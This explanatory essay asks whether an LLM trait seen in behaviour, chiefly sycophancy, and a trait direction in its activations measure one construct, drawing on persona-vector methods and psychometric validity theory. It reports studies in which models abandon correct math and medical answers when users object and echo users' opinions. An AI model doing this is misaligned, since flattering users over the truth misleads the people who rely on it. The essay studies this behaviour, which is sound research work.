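# Whether a language model's trait as seen in behaviour and its trait direction in activations are one construct

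## Two descriptions of a trait: behaviour and activations

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People who build and study these models often describe them as having character traits, such as caution or sycophancy, which is a tendency to flatter users and affirm what they already believe. A trait in this sense is a lasting tendency to respond in a recognisable way across different situations. Researchers can't observe a tendency directly, so they infer it from measurements. Psychologists call this kind of attribute a construct.

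Human traits are measured mostly through behaviour, including what people say about themselves. With a language model, anyone who has a copy of the network can also record its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. Researchers have found directions in these activations that they label with the names of traits. A model can therefore be called "sycophantic" because of how it answers or because of where its activations lie along the direction with that label.

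*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used both descriptions on the same models. One was OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. Three tests measured its behaviour. In SycEval, a simulated user disputes the model's answers to mathematical and medical questions, and the finished model gave up correct answers at a rate of 67.9%. In a set of opinion questions, the user describes their background and view, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The model's answer matched the user's view 93.5% of the time. In ELEPHANT, which uses requests for personal advice, another model checks whether each reply validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. OLMo 3 averaged 86.8%.

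For the internal description, the researchers used 450 of the opinion questions to compute a direction in the model's activations. They checked that pushing the activations one way or the other along this direction raised or lowered sycophancy, then scored each training text by how far it moved the model along the direction. They add that these scores do not establish causation.

Three percentages and a direction therefore share one name. Whether they are one finding depends on what each procedure records and on what "one" means.

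### What the behavioural measures record

A behavioural measure is any score computed from what a model outputs. Four kinds recur in this literature.

In a self-report, the model answers questions about itself, usually by marking agreement with a statement on a scale. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits typical of language models, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and put each item to each of 25 models 30 times. The answers were very stable from run to run, but a self-report is still only text the model generates about itself. When 151 people rated samples of the same models' replies to ordinary prompts, their ratings correlated with the self-reports at only .09 on average, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly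 less guarded than the average model, but the human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average in guardedness.

Narrower questions predict behaviour better, but only when the model answers them in the same conversation as the task. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked models what they intended to do in a specific kind of task and then gave them the task. For sycophancy, intention and behaviour correlated at .47 within one conversation, but the correlation collapsed when the researchers moved the task to a fresh one. In the shared conversation, the model generated its later answers from text that included its earlier ones, which may fully explain the correlation.

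A judge rating comes from a second model, which reads a reply and scores how strongly it shows a trait, usually from 0 to 100. The rating records how the text comes across to a reader. Judges cost little to run and can distinguish degrees of a trait. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite replies into seven graded levels of sycophancy, and the judge's scores followed the levels closely (a rank correlation of 0.887). But judges can differ from human raters in what they respond to. In the data that Contreras collected, judge models and humans broadly agreed about the 25 models (.51 on average), but the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at .87, compared with .44 for the humans' ratings.

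A situational-choice test gives the model a concrete dilemma and records which action it picks. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, rewrote questionnaire statements as requests for advice with two opposed courses of action. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and has not checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 recommended booking, while every human annotator preferred to wait. All 25 models in the study rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in dilemmas that divided human annotators. However, these are recommendations to somebody else, and advice can be rasher than the adviser's own behaviour.

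A task outcome is the result of a task with a fixed scoring rule, such as a changed answer or a sum of money given away. The scoring rule already contains a definition of the trait. In *THESIS-MoE*, Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) define sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user's stated belief. They present each question with and without the belief, and each time subtract the model's raw score for the answer that disagrees with the belief from its raw score for the answer that agrees. The difference between the two results is the "belief push". A model that would have agreed with the user anyway has a belief push near zero, but it counts as sycophantic on the opinion questions that Yang and colleagues used.

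These measures can give different results for the same reply. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of Gemma 2 27B to push it towards the role of a sceptic. The unaltered model complimented and agreed with a user posing as John Locke. The altered model respectfully disagreed with the user, but its recorded choice between the two answer options stayed the same. A judge would have scored a large change even though the task outcome was the same.

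The same split can appear throughout an experiment. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered Qwen 2.5-7B towards forgiveness in games about money and trust. In several games, the judge's forgiveness ratings rose while the model's choices became less forgiving. The model wrote warmly about rebuilding confidence but sent around $30 as a cautious first step.

Training can also lower one measure while raising others. Yang and colleagues compared the raw version of OLMo 3 with the version trained to follow instructions. The rate of abandoning correct answers fell from 78.4% to 60.5%, while agreement with opinions rose from 71.6% to 79.6% and the ELEPHANT score rose from 52.9% to 83.9%. The comparison is rough because raw models often produce incoherent text, which the researchers had to filter, and some prompts had to be adapted. Still, anyone who wants to match a direction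 to behaviour has to choose which behaviour to measure.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, which then passes through a series of layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer adds to the numbers in the list and has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens in the text, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token separately.

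The running total is called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write it as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the list after the attention part has added to it but before the MLP has. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, describes the stream as a shared memory that the layers update in turn. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the final list.

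A model's activations at a layer are the numbers in this list. A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space. Researchers look for concepts in directions because the individual entries are hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues explain that a single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. Directions are also useful because each layer works by adding a list of numbers to the stream, and an experimenter can add another list in the same way.

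### How researchers extract a trait direction

Chen and colleagues published the standard method in 2025 and called the vectors it produces persona vectors. A persona is the character a model presents in a conversation. Later papers use the same method with small variations.

1. The researcher writes a description of the trait. For altruism, Sun and Zhang described replies that emphasise "benefiting other people, often at a cost or risk to the speaker".
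2. From the description come opposed system prompts, which are standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, set "sycophantic" against "candid". One of their sycophantic prompts includes the words "Agree with their opinions and tell them what they want to hear". They wrote five versions for each side.
3. The model answers the same questions under both sets of prompts. Wu and Henriksson used 20 questions per trait, Sun and Zhang 50.
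4. A judge model scores the replies, and the researcher discards the failures. Wu and Henriksson kept a reply only if it scored at least 50 out of 100 both for the intended trait and for coherence. Sun and Zhang kept a pair only if the trait-showing reply scored 50 or more and its counterpart scored less.
5. The researcher runs the surviving replies through the model, records the activations, averages them within each group and subtracts one average from the other.

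In the notation of Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, who applied the recipe to 53 traits, the last step is

$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x \in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x \in D_t^-} h_\ell(x)$$

The set $D_t^+$ contains the replies that show trait $t$, and $D_t^-$ contains the replies that suppress it. The term $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, averaged over all the tokens of reply $x$. The result, $v_{t,\ell}$, is the trait direction at layer $\ell$. Researchers usually use a layer near the middle or somewhat later. Wu and Henriksson used the one at about half depth, and Sun and Zhang used layer 20 of 28. The method scales easily, and Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied a version of it to 240 traits in *The Assistant Axis*.

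Computing a trait direction depends on behavioural labels from the start. Before anyone computes an average, a person decides in ordinary language what counts as sycophantic, prompts are designed to elicit that behaviour, and a judge confirms that the replies show it. Some agreement between direction and behaviour is therefore built in, especially when the same judge's ratings are used to measure the behaviour. Sun and Zhang used GPT-4.1-mini both to filter replies for the recipe and to rate the results, and they name this as a possible circularity.

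The subtraction also keeps any other difference between the two groups of replies. If the sycophantic replies are longer or more cheerful, the direction also includes length and cheerfulness. Hassani and colleagues raise a similar problem with an older method, contrastive activation addition, which Yang and colleagues used for OLMo 3. This method compares two copies of an opinion question, one filled in with the answer letter that agrees with the user and one with the letter that does not. The resulting direction may mix sycophancy with the representation of the particular answer. Hassani and colleagues instead hold the answer fixed and vary only whether the user has stated a belief. Both results are called sycophancy directions, even though they come from different comparisons.

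### Projection, steering and removal

Three operations on a trait direction recur throughout this research, and they can be illustrated in two dimensions. Suppose replies that show the trait have a mean activation of (4, 2) and replies that suppress it have a mean of (1, −2). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives the trait direction, (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8).

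Now take a new reply whose activation is (2, 1).

| Operation | Formula | Result for (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | $p = h \cdot \hat v$ | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 |
| Steering by one unit | $h + \hat v$ | (2.6, 1.8) |
| Removal | $h - p\,\hat v$ | (0.8, −0.6) |

Projection measures how far an activation lies along the direction, and researchers use this number to measure the trait. The two group means project to 4.0 and −1.0, so a projection of 2.0 falls between them, slightly closer to the trait-showing group. Zero has no special meaning on this scale. Projection also ignores any differences perpendicular to the direction. The activations (−2, 4) and (2, 1) are far apart, but both project to 2.0. In a real model, projection reduces thousands of numbers to one, and Bohacek and colleagues argue that such a number can help detect that a behaviour is present but is a poor guide to its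 degree.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text, which changes the input to every later layer. In the example, one unit of steering raises the projection from 2.0 to 3.0. Papers differ in how they scale the direction, which makes their steering strengths hard to compare. Wu and Henriksson add twice the raw difference of means, which would turn (2, 1) into (8, 9). Kelkar and colleagues use unit directions and multiply them by 2,000 in Gemma 2 27B but by 200 in Qwen 3 32B, where the activations are smaller.

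Removal subtracts exactly the part of the activation that lies along the direction. Researchers then check whether the behaviour has gone as well. Hassani and colleagues stress that removal differs from steering backwards, which subtracts a fixed amount. For example, the activation (0.8, −0.6) has a projection of zero, so removal leaves it unchanged. Subtracting the full vector (3, 4) would move it to (−2.2, −4.6), with a projection of −5, well beyond the mean of the trait-suppressing replies. A fixed subtraction can therefore disturb a model where the trait was never active.

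### Four meanings of "the same construct"

The claim that sycophancy in behaviour and the sycophancy direction are the same construct could mean any of four things. Each needs different evidence, and it is not always clear from a paper which one is meant.

The strongest claim is *strict identity*, which holds that a model's being sycophantic is the same thing as its activations lying far along the direction, just as water is H₂O. One clear case of either without the other would refute this claim, if both measurements were sound. Another difficulty is that a direction belongs to one layer of one network. The vector (3, 4) in one model has no meaning in another model's coordinates, yet people call both models "sycophantic" and mean the same thing by it. An identity would therefore have to hold separately for each model, or rest on a description of the direction that does not depend on coordinates.

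A more modest claim is that projection and behaviour are *two measures of one underlying attribute*, just as a mercury thermometer and an electronic one both measure temperature. Some disagreement is tolerable, because every instrument has errors, but the measures should agree with each other more than they agree with measures of other traits. Psychologists call these requirements convergent and discriminant validity. The agreement also has to come from the attribute. Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish scores that share a cause in the model's stable state from scores that match only because one is still in the conversation when the model produces the other.

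If two sets of measures tap the same attributes, the attributes should also form similar groups in both. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) tests this on 24 versions of one model, each trained to show a different trait. The traits formed six groups in behaviour. Only one of these groups, empathy, reappeared in the activations above chance, and traits that were opposites in behaviour did not have opposite directions. This counts against a simple version of the shared-attribute claim, but not decisively, because about half the length of each direction came from a shift common to all the trained versions, which could obscure finer structure.

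The third claim is that the direction is *part of the mechanism* that produces the behaviour. Testing this causal claim requires interventions. Hassani and colleagues distinguish a component that produces a shift in the answer from one that merely encodes it, and test for the difference by swapping activations between matched runs. The component is necessary if inserting its activation from a run without the user's belief undoes the shift, and sufficient if inserting its activation from a run with the belief creates the shift. The claim is limited to "part of" the mechanism because the direction may not be all of it. Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests need not be the only representation of refusal in the model, or the whole of it.

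The weakest claim is *mere correlation*, meaning that projection and behaviour rise and fall together over some range of cases. Sun and Zhang found this for altruism: prompts that encouraged generosity raised both the judge's ratings and the projections across six games. The direction had been derived from prompts of the same type, which makes the result less surprising. A correlation can still be enough for practical monitoring, as long as future cases resemble those already tested.

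If the trait in behaviour and the direction in activations were strictly identical, they would also be correlated. The other claims are more independent of one another than they seem. A projection could be a good measure of a trait even if the rest of the network makes no use of it, just as a thermometer measures a room's temperature without warming the room. A direction could also help produce sycophantic replies without its projection showing which replies are more sycophantic, because other parts of the network may add to its effect or cancel it.

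The steering evidence for OLMo 3 concerns mechanism. Yang and colleagues validated steering by its effect on the answer letter in opinion questions, the same kind of question from which they had extracted the direction. This effect does not show whether the direction contributes to the 67.9% result on SycEval, where the model gives up a correct answer in mathematics or medicine because a user objected.

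## How psychologists test whether two measures share a construct

Psychologists have long had to decide whether a questionnaire, a teacher's opinion and a reaction in the laboratory all measure the same thing in a person. They can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they have only scores to work from, and every score contains errors.

One way to check a new test is to compare it with a trusted standard, which psychologists call a criterion. But the criterion may be no better than the test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine checking a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is not obviously better evidence of rigidity than the patient's behaviour on the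 test. Similarly, in language model research, the recipe for a trait direction uses judge ratings as the criterion, although they are fallible too.

### Summaries and hidden causes

How to test a construct depends on what kind of thing it is supposed to be. In *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) distinguish two kinds. An intervening variable summarises observed relations. For example, to state a wire's electrical resistance is to state how much current a given voltage will produce. A hypothetical construct, such as the electron, refers to something that exists beyond the observations that support it.

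The two kinds can be wrong in different ways. Clark Hull defined "habit strength" as a product of four functions, which depend on the number of rewards an animal has received, their size, their delay, and the interval between stimulus and response. If Hull's equations fit the animals' behaviour, nobody can accept the data and reject habit strength, because the term only names part of the equations. But if habit strength also refers to some change in the nervous system, the theory could be false even if the equations fit perfectly. MacCorquodale and Meehl call this extra content "surplus meaning", a phrase they take from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

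MacCorquodale and Meehl object to surplus meaning only when it is added unannounced. Psychoanalysts introduced libido as a general name for sexual needs, then later explained symptoms by saying that libido flows and gets dammed up, although the nervous system has no structures that could carry or block such a flow. They therefore require a hypothetical construct to be compatible with what is known at the next level down, which is physiology in the case of psychology.

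"Sycophancy" can summarise how often a model sides with its users, or name an internal state that makes the model side with them. Measurements of activations can be evidence for or against such a state, but they could not show that the summary is wrong.

### The nomological network

Cronbach and Meehl explain how to test a construct that has surplus meaning. In their view, saying what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They call the whole system of laws a nomological network. Some laws connect constructs with each other, but at least some must involve observables.

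In their example, students' scores on a test correlate at .50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. A researcher can use the test to predict sweating without deciding what the test measures. But a researcher who claims that it measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. In further studies, the scores correlate at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at .68 with an established anxiety scale. They barely correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

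On this account, two very different procedures measure the same thing if a theory ties them to the same construct, even if nobody compares them directly. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas at room temperature, though they measure them differently, because one theory covers both. Similarly, a judge's rating and a projection onto the sycophancy direction could measure one construct if a theory of sycophancy made the same predictions for both and the predictions held. For instance, both should rise after training that rewards agreement with users, and neither should depend on the length of the reply.

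A measure can also become more trusted than the criterion that first justified it. People originally trusted the mercury thermometer because it agreed roughly with their sense of touch. They then found that observers agreed better about the mercury than about how hot things felt, and that melting points were far more regular when measured with it. Eventually the kinetic theory of gases explained why it worked. Cronbach and Meehl call this the "bootstraps" effect. A projection onto a direction computed from a judge's labels could likewise become a better measure than the judge's ratings, so its origin does not disqualify it. But it would have to reveal regularities that the ratings miss, as the thermometer did with touch, for example by predicting behaviour that the ratings fail to predict.

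Cronbach and Meehl acknowledge that a failed prediction in the network is ambiguous. If two tests of one construct don't correlate as expected, either test or the construct itself may be at fault. They also warn against declaring a test simply "valid" and recommend estimating how much of the variation in its scores the construct explains. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that at least 16% of the reliable variation has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at .60 with performance on a problem that requires invention, at least about 36% is relevant, so the true share lies between 36% and 84%. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers have followed this advice, which leaves the validity of many popular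 measures unknown.

### The realist reply

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) object to this approach in *The Concept of Validity*. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A test can have all the expected correlations and still fail this standard, because something else may produce them. If longer replies received higher sycophancy ratings and also had higher projections onto the trait direction, the two measures would correlate even if neither measured sycophancy. They therefore want researchers to study the process that leads from the attribute to the score, rather than the attribute's relations to other attributes.

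In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) considers this standard too demanding for language models at present. Freiesleben argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, as opposed to behaving like something that reasons. Research on models' internals might supply an answer, but it has mainly found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. If a realist instead identified the capability with the behaviour itself, the causal account would differ little from a network of correlations, because performance on one kind of task doesn't cause performance on another. Freiesleben prefers the network and notes that it has a practical advantage, since it is much easier to give a very large number of tests to one model than to the same group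 of people.

Freiesleben writes about capabilities, and the objection is weaker for traits that have a candidate direction. Steering along that direction can change the scores, which is some of the causal evidence that Borsboom and colleagues ask for. But this doesn't show whether differences in behaviour that occur without steering also come from differences along the direction.

### One name for two things, two names for one

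Psychologists call it the jingle fallacy to assume that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy to assume that they capture different things because their names differ.

In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault on others, while another includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the other that it does not. Assuming that they mean the same construct because they use the same word would be the jingle fallacy. "Sycophancy" in language models carries the same risk, since training lowered one of Yang and colleagues' three measures of it and raised the other two.

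Social intelligence is a well-known example of a jangle. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike compared a test of social intelligence with a test of "mental alertness". Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, re-examined six of the subtests. Three were meant to measure social intelligence and covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states. These three correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, but with the mental alertness subtests at .29 to .48. The data did not support treating social intelligence as a separate ability.

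### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske devised a procedure that can expose both mistakes. It starts from the observation that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. A questionnaire score depends partly on how readily someone agrees with statements in general, and a rating depends partly on the rater's overall opinion of the person. Two scores can therefore correlate because they share a trait or because they share a method, and a single correlation is not enough to tell which.

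The solution is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and to correlate everything with everything. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for the resulting table:

1. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree, with a correlation clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. This same-trait correlation should be higher than the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method.
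3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods are used.

Agreement between methods is evidence of convergent validity, and the other three requirements concern discriminant validity. The methods should be as independent as possible. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale, which runs from agreement between very similar methods (reliability) to agreement between very different ones (validity).

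Many early trait tests did badly when compared with other measures of the same traits. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates rated each child's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated with each other at .63 to .78, but their ratings of each trait correlated with the word-association scores for that trait at only .10 to .16. The classmates had apparently based all four ratings on one overall impression of the child, which psychologists call a halo effect. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children also tend to be honest.

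### A worked example: sycophancy and warmth

Suppose a researcher collects 200 replies from one model. A judge model rates each reply for sycophancy and for warmth, and the researcher projects the model's activations for each reply onto a sycophancy direction and a warmth direction. The following correlations are invented.

| | Judge: sycophancy | Judge: warmth | Projection: sycophancy | Projection: warmth |
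|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: sycophancy** | – | | | |
| **Judge: warmth** | 0.30 | – | | |
| **Projection: sycophancy** | 0.60 | 0.45 | – | |
| **Projection: warmth** | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 | – |

Scores from the two methods correlate at 0.60 for sycophancy and 0.55 for warmth, which is good convergent evidence. Both correlations are higher than the 0.50 and 0.45 between measures that share neither trait nor method, but the margin is small. With 200 replies, the 95% confidence interval around 0.55 runs from about 0.45 to 0.64, so a new sample could easily reverse the order.

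The judge's ratings pass the comparison with other traits measured by the same method, but the projections fail it. The correlations of 0.60 and 0.55 are both well above the 0.30 between the judge's ratings of sycophancy and warmth. However, the sycophancy projection correlates at 0.75 with the warmth projection and at only 0.60 with the judge's rating of sycophancy, so a reply's warmth projection predicts its sycophancy projection better than the judge's sycophancy rating does.

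The researcher cannot test the pattern requirement here, because two traits form only one pair. With a third trait, such as caution, the researcher could check whether sycophancy and warmth are the closest pair under every combination of methods.

Sycophantic replies may really tend to be warm, but if that explained the 0.75 correlation between the projections, the judge's ratings should show a similar relation, and they correlate at only 0.30. Campbell and Fiske estimate the effect of a shared method by comparing correlations within one method with the matching correlations across methods. The correlation is 0.75 within the projections and averages 0.475 across methods, which suggests that the projections have a good deal in common besides the traits. Adjusting statistically for both judge ratings lowers the correlation between the projections only from 0.75 to about 0.58. Some of the remainder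 could be real warmth or sycophancy that the judge missed, but much of it probably comes from the method.

There are at least two ways this could happen. The recipe may have put the same unwanted ingredient, such as cheerfulness, into both directions, so that they point partly the same way. The projections can also correlate when the directions have nothing in common. If $\hat v_s$ and $\hat v_w$ are the unit directions for sycophancy and warmth, the correlation between their projections is

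$$r = \frac{\hat v_s^\top \Sigma\, \hat v_w}{\sqrt{\hat v_s^\top \Sigma\, \hat v_s}\;\sqrt{\hat v_w^\top \Sigma\, \hat v_w}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each entry varies across replies and how the entries vary together. Take two perpendicular directions in two dimensions, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Suppose the activations have a variance of 7 along the first axis and 1 along the second, perhaps because the first axis follows the length of the reply. The numerator is then 3.5 − 0.5 = 3, each projection has a variance of 3.5 + 0.5 = 4, and the correlation is 3/4 = 0.75. Checking the angle between two directions is therefore not enough to show that their readings are distinct.

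If the judge that rates the behaviour also selected the replies used to compute the directions, the two methods are not independent, and every correlation between a judge rating and a projection may be too high. In such cases, Campbell and Fiske advise looking at relative validity. The same-trait correlations average 0.575 and the cross-trait correlations 0.475, so only about 0.10 of the agreement is specific to the trait, much less than a paper would suggest by reporting the 0.60 alone.

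### Matrices for language models

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) was an early use of the matrix on language models. The researchers gave 18 models two questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, that both measure the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Correlations need many varied cases, so the researchers asked each model every question under 1,250 variations of the prompt, which included short biographies, such as one of a person who likes to remodel homes.

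In the best models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait correlated at 0.90 on average, about 0.5 higher than the correlations for different traits. In models without training to follow instructions, the same-trait correlations were close to zero. Both questionnaires ask a model to rate statements on a five-point scale. Because the methods are so similar, the high correlations in the best models are closer to reliability than to validity on Campbell and Fiske's continuum.

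A later study, *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), used methods that differ more. It tested user simulators, which are language models instructed to play a particular user. Each simulator answered a questionnaire about itself, chose between courses of action in 30 situations, and wrote free replies that a judge model scored. All three methods covered the same six narrow traits, including assertiveness, respectfulness and creative imagination. One set of personas consisted of 75 real people and fictional characters from the Personality Database, a website where visitors vote on personalities. The researchers described these personas to four models in five ways and computed a matrix for each of the 20 combinations.

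Scores for the same trait from different methods correlated at 0.73 on average. In 99% of 360 tests, the same-trait correlation was significantly above zero. In 79%, it was higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, and in 71% it was higher than those between different traits measured by the same method. Overall, 68% of tests met all three requirements. For personas taken from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the average correlation was 0.69 and 75% of tests met all three requirements. For personas from LMSYS, another such collection, the figures were 0.61 and 63%.

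Results varied widely between traits, which the averages don't show. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test. For creative imagination, the same-trait correlation exceeded its correlations with other traits measured by the same method in only 18% of the tests on the Personality Database personas. Validating the method on respectfulness therefore gives no grounds for trusting it on creative imagination.

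The source of the agreement is also unclear. All three methods included the persona's description in the prompt, and the same model produced all the answers, so Zhang and colleagues cannot rule out that a shared response style raised the correlations. Agreement with the website visitors' votes was lower, at 0.62 for the questionnaire, 0.57 for the choices and 0.52 for the free replies, though the votes are a rough standard, which may explain part of the difference. A model that follows a description consistently also may not be consistent when it answers as itself, and Contreras found almost no relation between self-reports and human ratings when models answered as themselves.

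Serapio-García et al. and Zhang et al. compare only behavioural methods. Their matrices contain no projections, so they don't show whether a trait direction would meet the same requirements. An experiment on valence, discussed below, applies these requirements to a direction.

### Whether human constructs carry over to models

A matrix can show that several measures of "agreeableness" agree in a language model, but not that they measure what the word means in people. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, uses the term "measurement phantoms" for statistical regularities that researchers mistake for psychological phenomena. Being able to answer a questionnaire validated on people does not make the questionnaire valid for a model. A model may endorse "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes a lasting self and a body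 that threats can harm, and nobody has established that a language model has either.

Some of the evidence Lin reviews is about unreliable answers. In one study, models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. In another, relabelling two options in a moral dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences.

Psychologists use factor analysis to find a small number of underlying dimensions that would explain which answers tend to go together. They expect it to find five in people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire. Lin lists the failure to reproduce the human dimensions in models' answers among the main threats to this kind of research. One possible cause is that training inclines models to give socially desirable answers. If a model endorses nearly every attractive statement, factor analysis can find a single factor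 of general niceness instead of separate traits. The questionnaire will then appear unusually reliable, because all the answers agree.

A collapse of this kind would also matter for trait directions. In practice, the method for finding them returns a direction for any label a researcher tries, so five directions named after five human traits are not evidence that the model has five separate tendencies.

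Some evidence does suggest that models share part of the human nomological network. In the larger instruction-trained models that Serapio-García and colleagues tested, questionnaire scores were related to other scales much as they are in people. Agreeableness went with low aggression, and openness with creativity. However, the other scales were questionnaires too, and a model trained on human text has learned which descriptions of people belong together. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the abilities behind language understanding help produce these relations. A model could therefore reproduce the human pattern from its knowledge of words without behaving in the corresponding ways. Relations between questionnaire scores and what models do outside questionnaires would be much stronger evidence.

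Freiesleben still recommends starting from human theories, because people will interpret a word like "reasoning" in its human sense however a technical paper defines it. A definition that ignores this sense will therefore mislead them. Researchers can then revise the network for models where the data require it. Lin holds instead that researchers must justify a human attribute before they apply it to a model. Lin proposes developing "computational analogs", which keep a construct's theoretical role but allow for a different underlying mechanism. Contreras's items about habits typical of language models are closer to this approach. They avoid borrowing a human trait, but researchers then can't draw on decades of human research to predict what else the trait should correlate with.

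## The view that behaviour and direction measure one trait

Many researchers treat a trait direction as a second way to measure what a judge or a questionnaire already measures. On this view, a model has some level of a trait such as extraversion, and both its replies and its activations depend on that level.

Three kinds of finding support the view. Prompts that change a model's behaviour also shift the projection of its activations onto the trait direction, as Sun and Zhang found for altruism. Steering along that direction also changes behaviour. In *PERSONA* (2026), a judge's ratings of a trait rose steadily with steering strength, although traits that conflict with safety training, such as self-interest, were harder to steer. The effects can also extend to tasks that were not used to find the direction, such as tests of reasoning or social skill. A single underlying attribute would explain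 all three findings, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation.

The relations between trait directions offer some further support. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) finds that they closely match the relations between people's impressions of personality, and that the main axes in both are warmth and competence. Random artefacts would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but it could come from a model's knowledge of words alone, as could the human-like questionnaire scores discussed above.

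The simplest version of the one-trait view is a pair of equations. Let $t$ be the attribute, $b$ a judge's rating and $p$ the projection, each rescaled to have a variance of 1:

$$b = \lambda_b t + e_b, \qquad p = \lambda_p t + e_p$$

Here $\lambda_b$ and $\lambda_p$ are the strengths with which the two measures depend on the attribute, and $e_b$ and $e_p$ are errors unrelated to it. The correlation between the measures is then

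$$r = \lambda_b \lambda_p + \mathrm{cov}(e_b, e_p)$$

If the errors are uncorrelated, strengths of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 give the same correlation if the errors have a covariance of 0.36, since 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.56. The errors might covary because longer replies raise both scores, for example. For the one-trait view to hold, most of the correlation must come from the product of the strengths.

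Steering fits these equations less well than it seems to. In them the projection is an effect of the attribute, so changing the projection would not change the attribute. If steering changes behaviour, later layers must be responding to the direction, so the direction does more than measure the attribute. The strongest version of the view therefore holds that the attribute is a state of the activations, and that the direction captures this state well enough to be used both to measure it and to change it.

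### Mutual manipulability

In 2007, the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether a part of a system contributes to what the whole system does. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) restates its conditions: the part must lie within the system, some change to the part's activity must change the system's activity, and some change to the system's activity must change the part's. The paper's main example is a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. A researcher can stimulate or silence a neuron and watch for the retreat, then tap the worm's head and record from the neuron.

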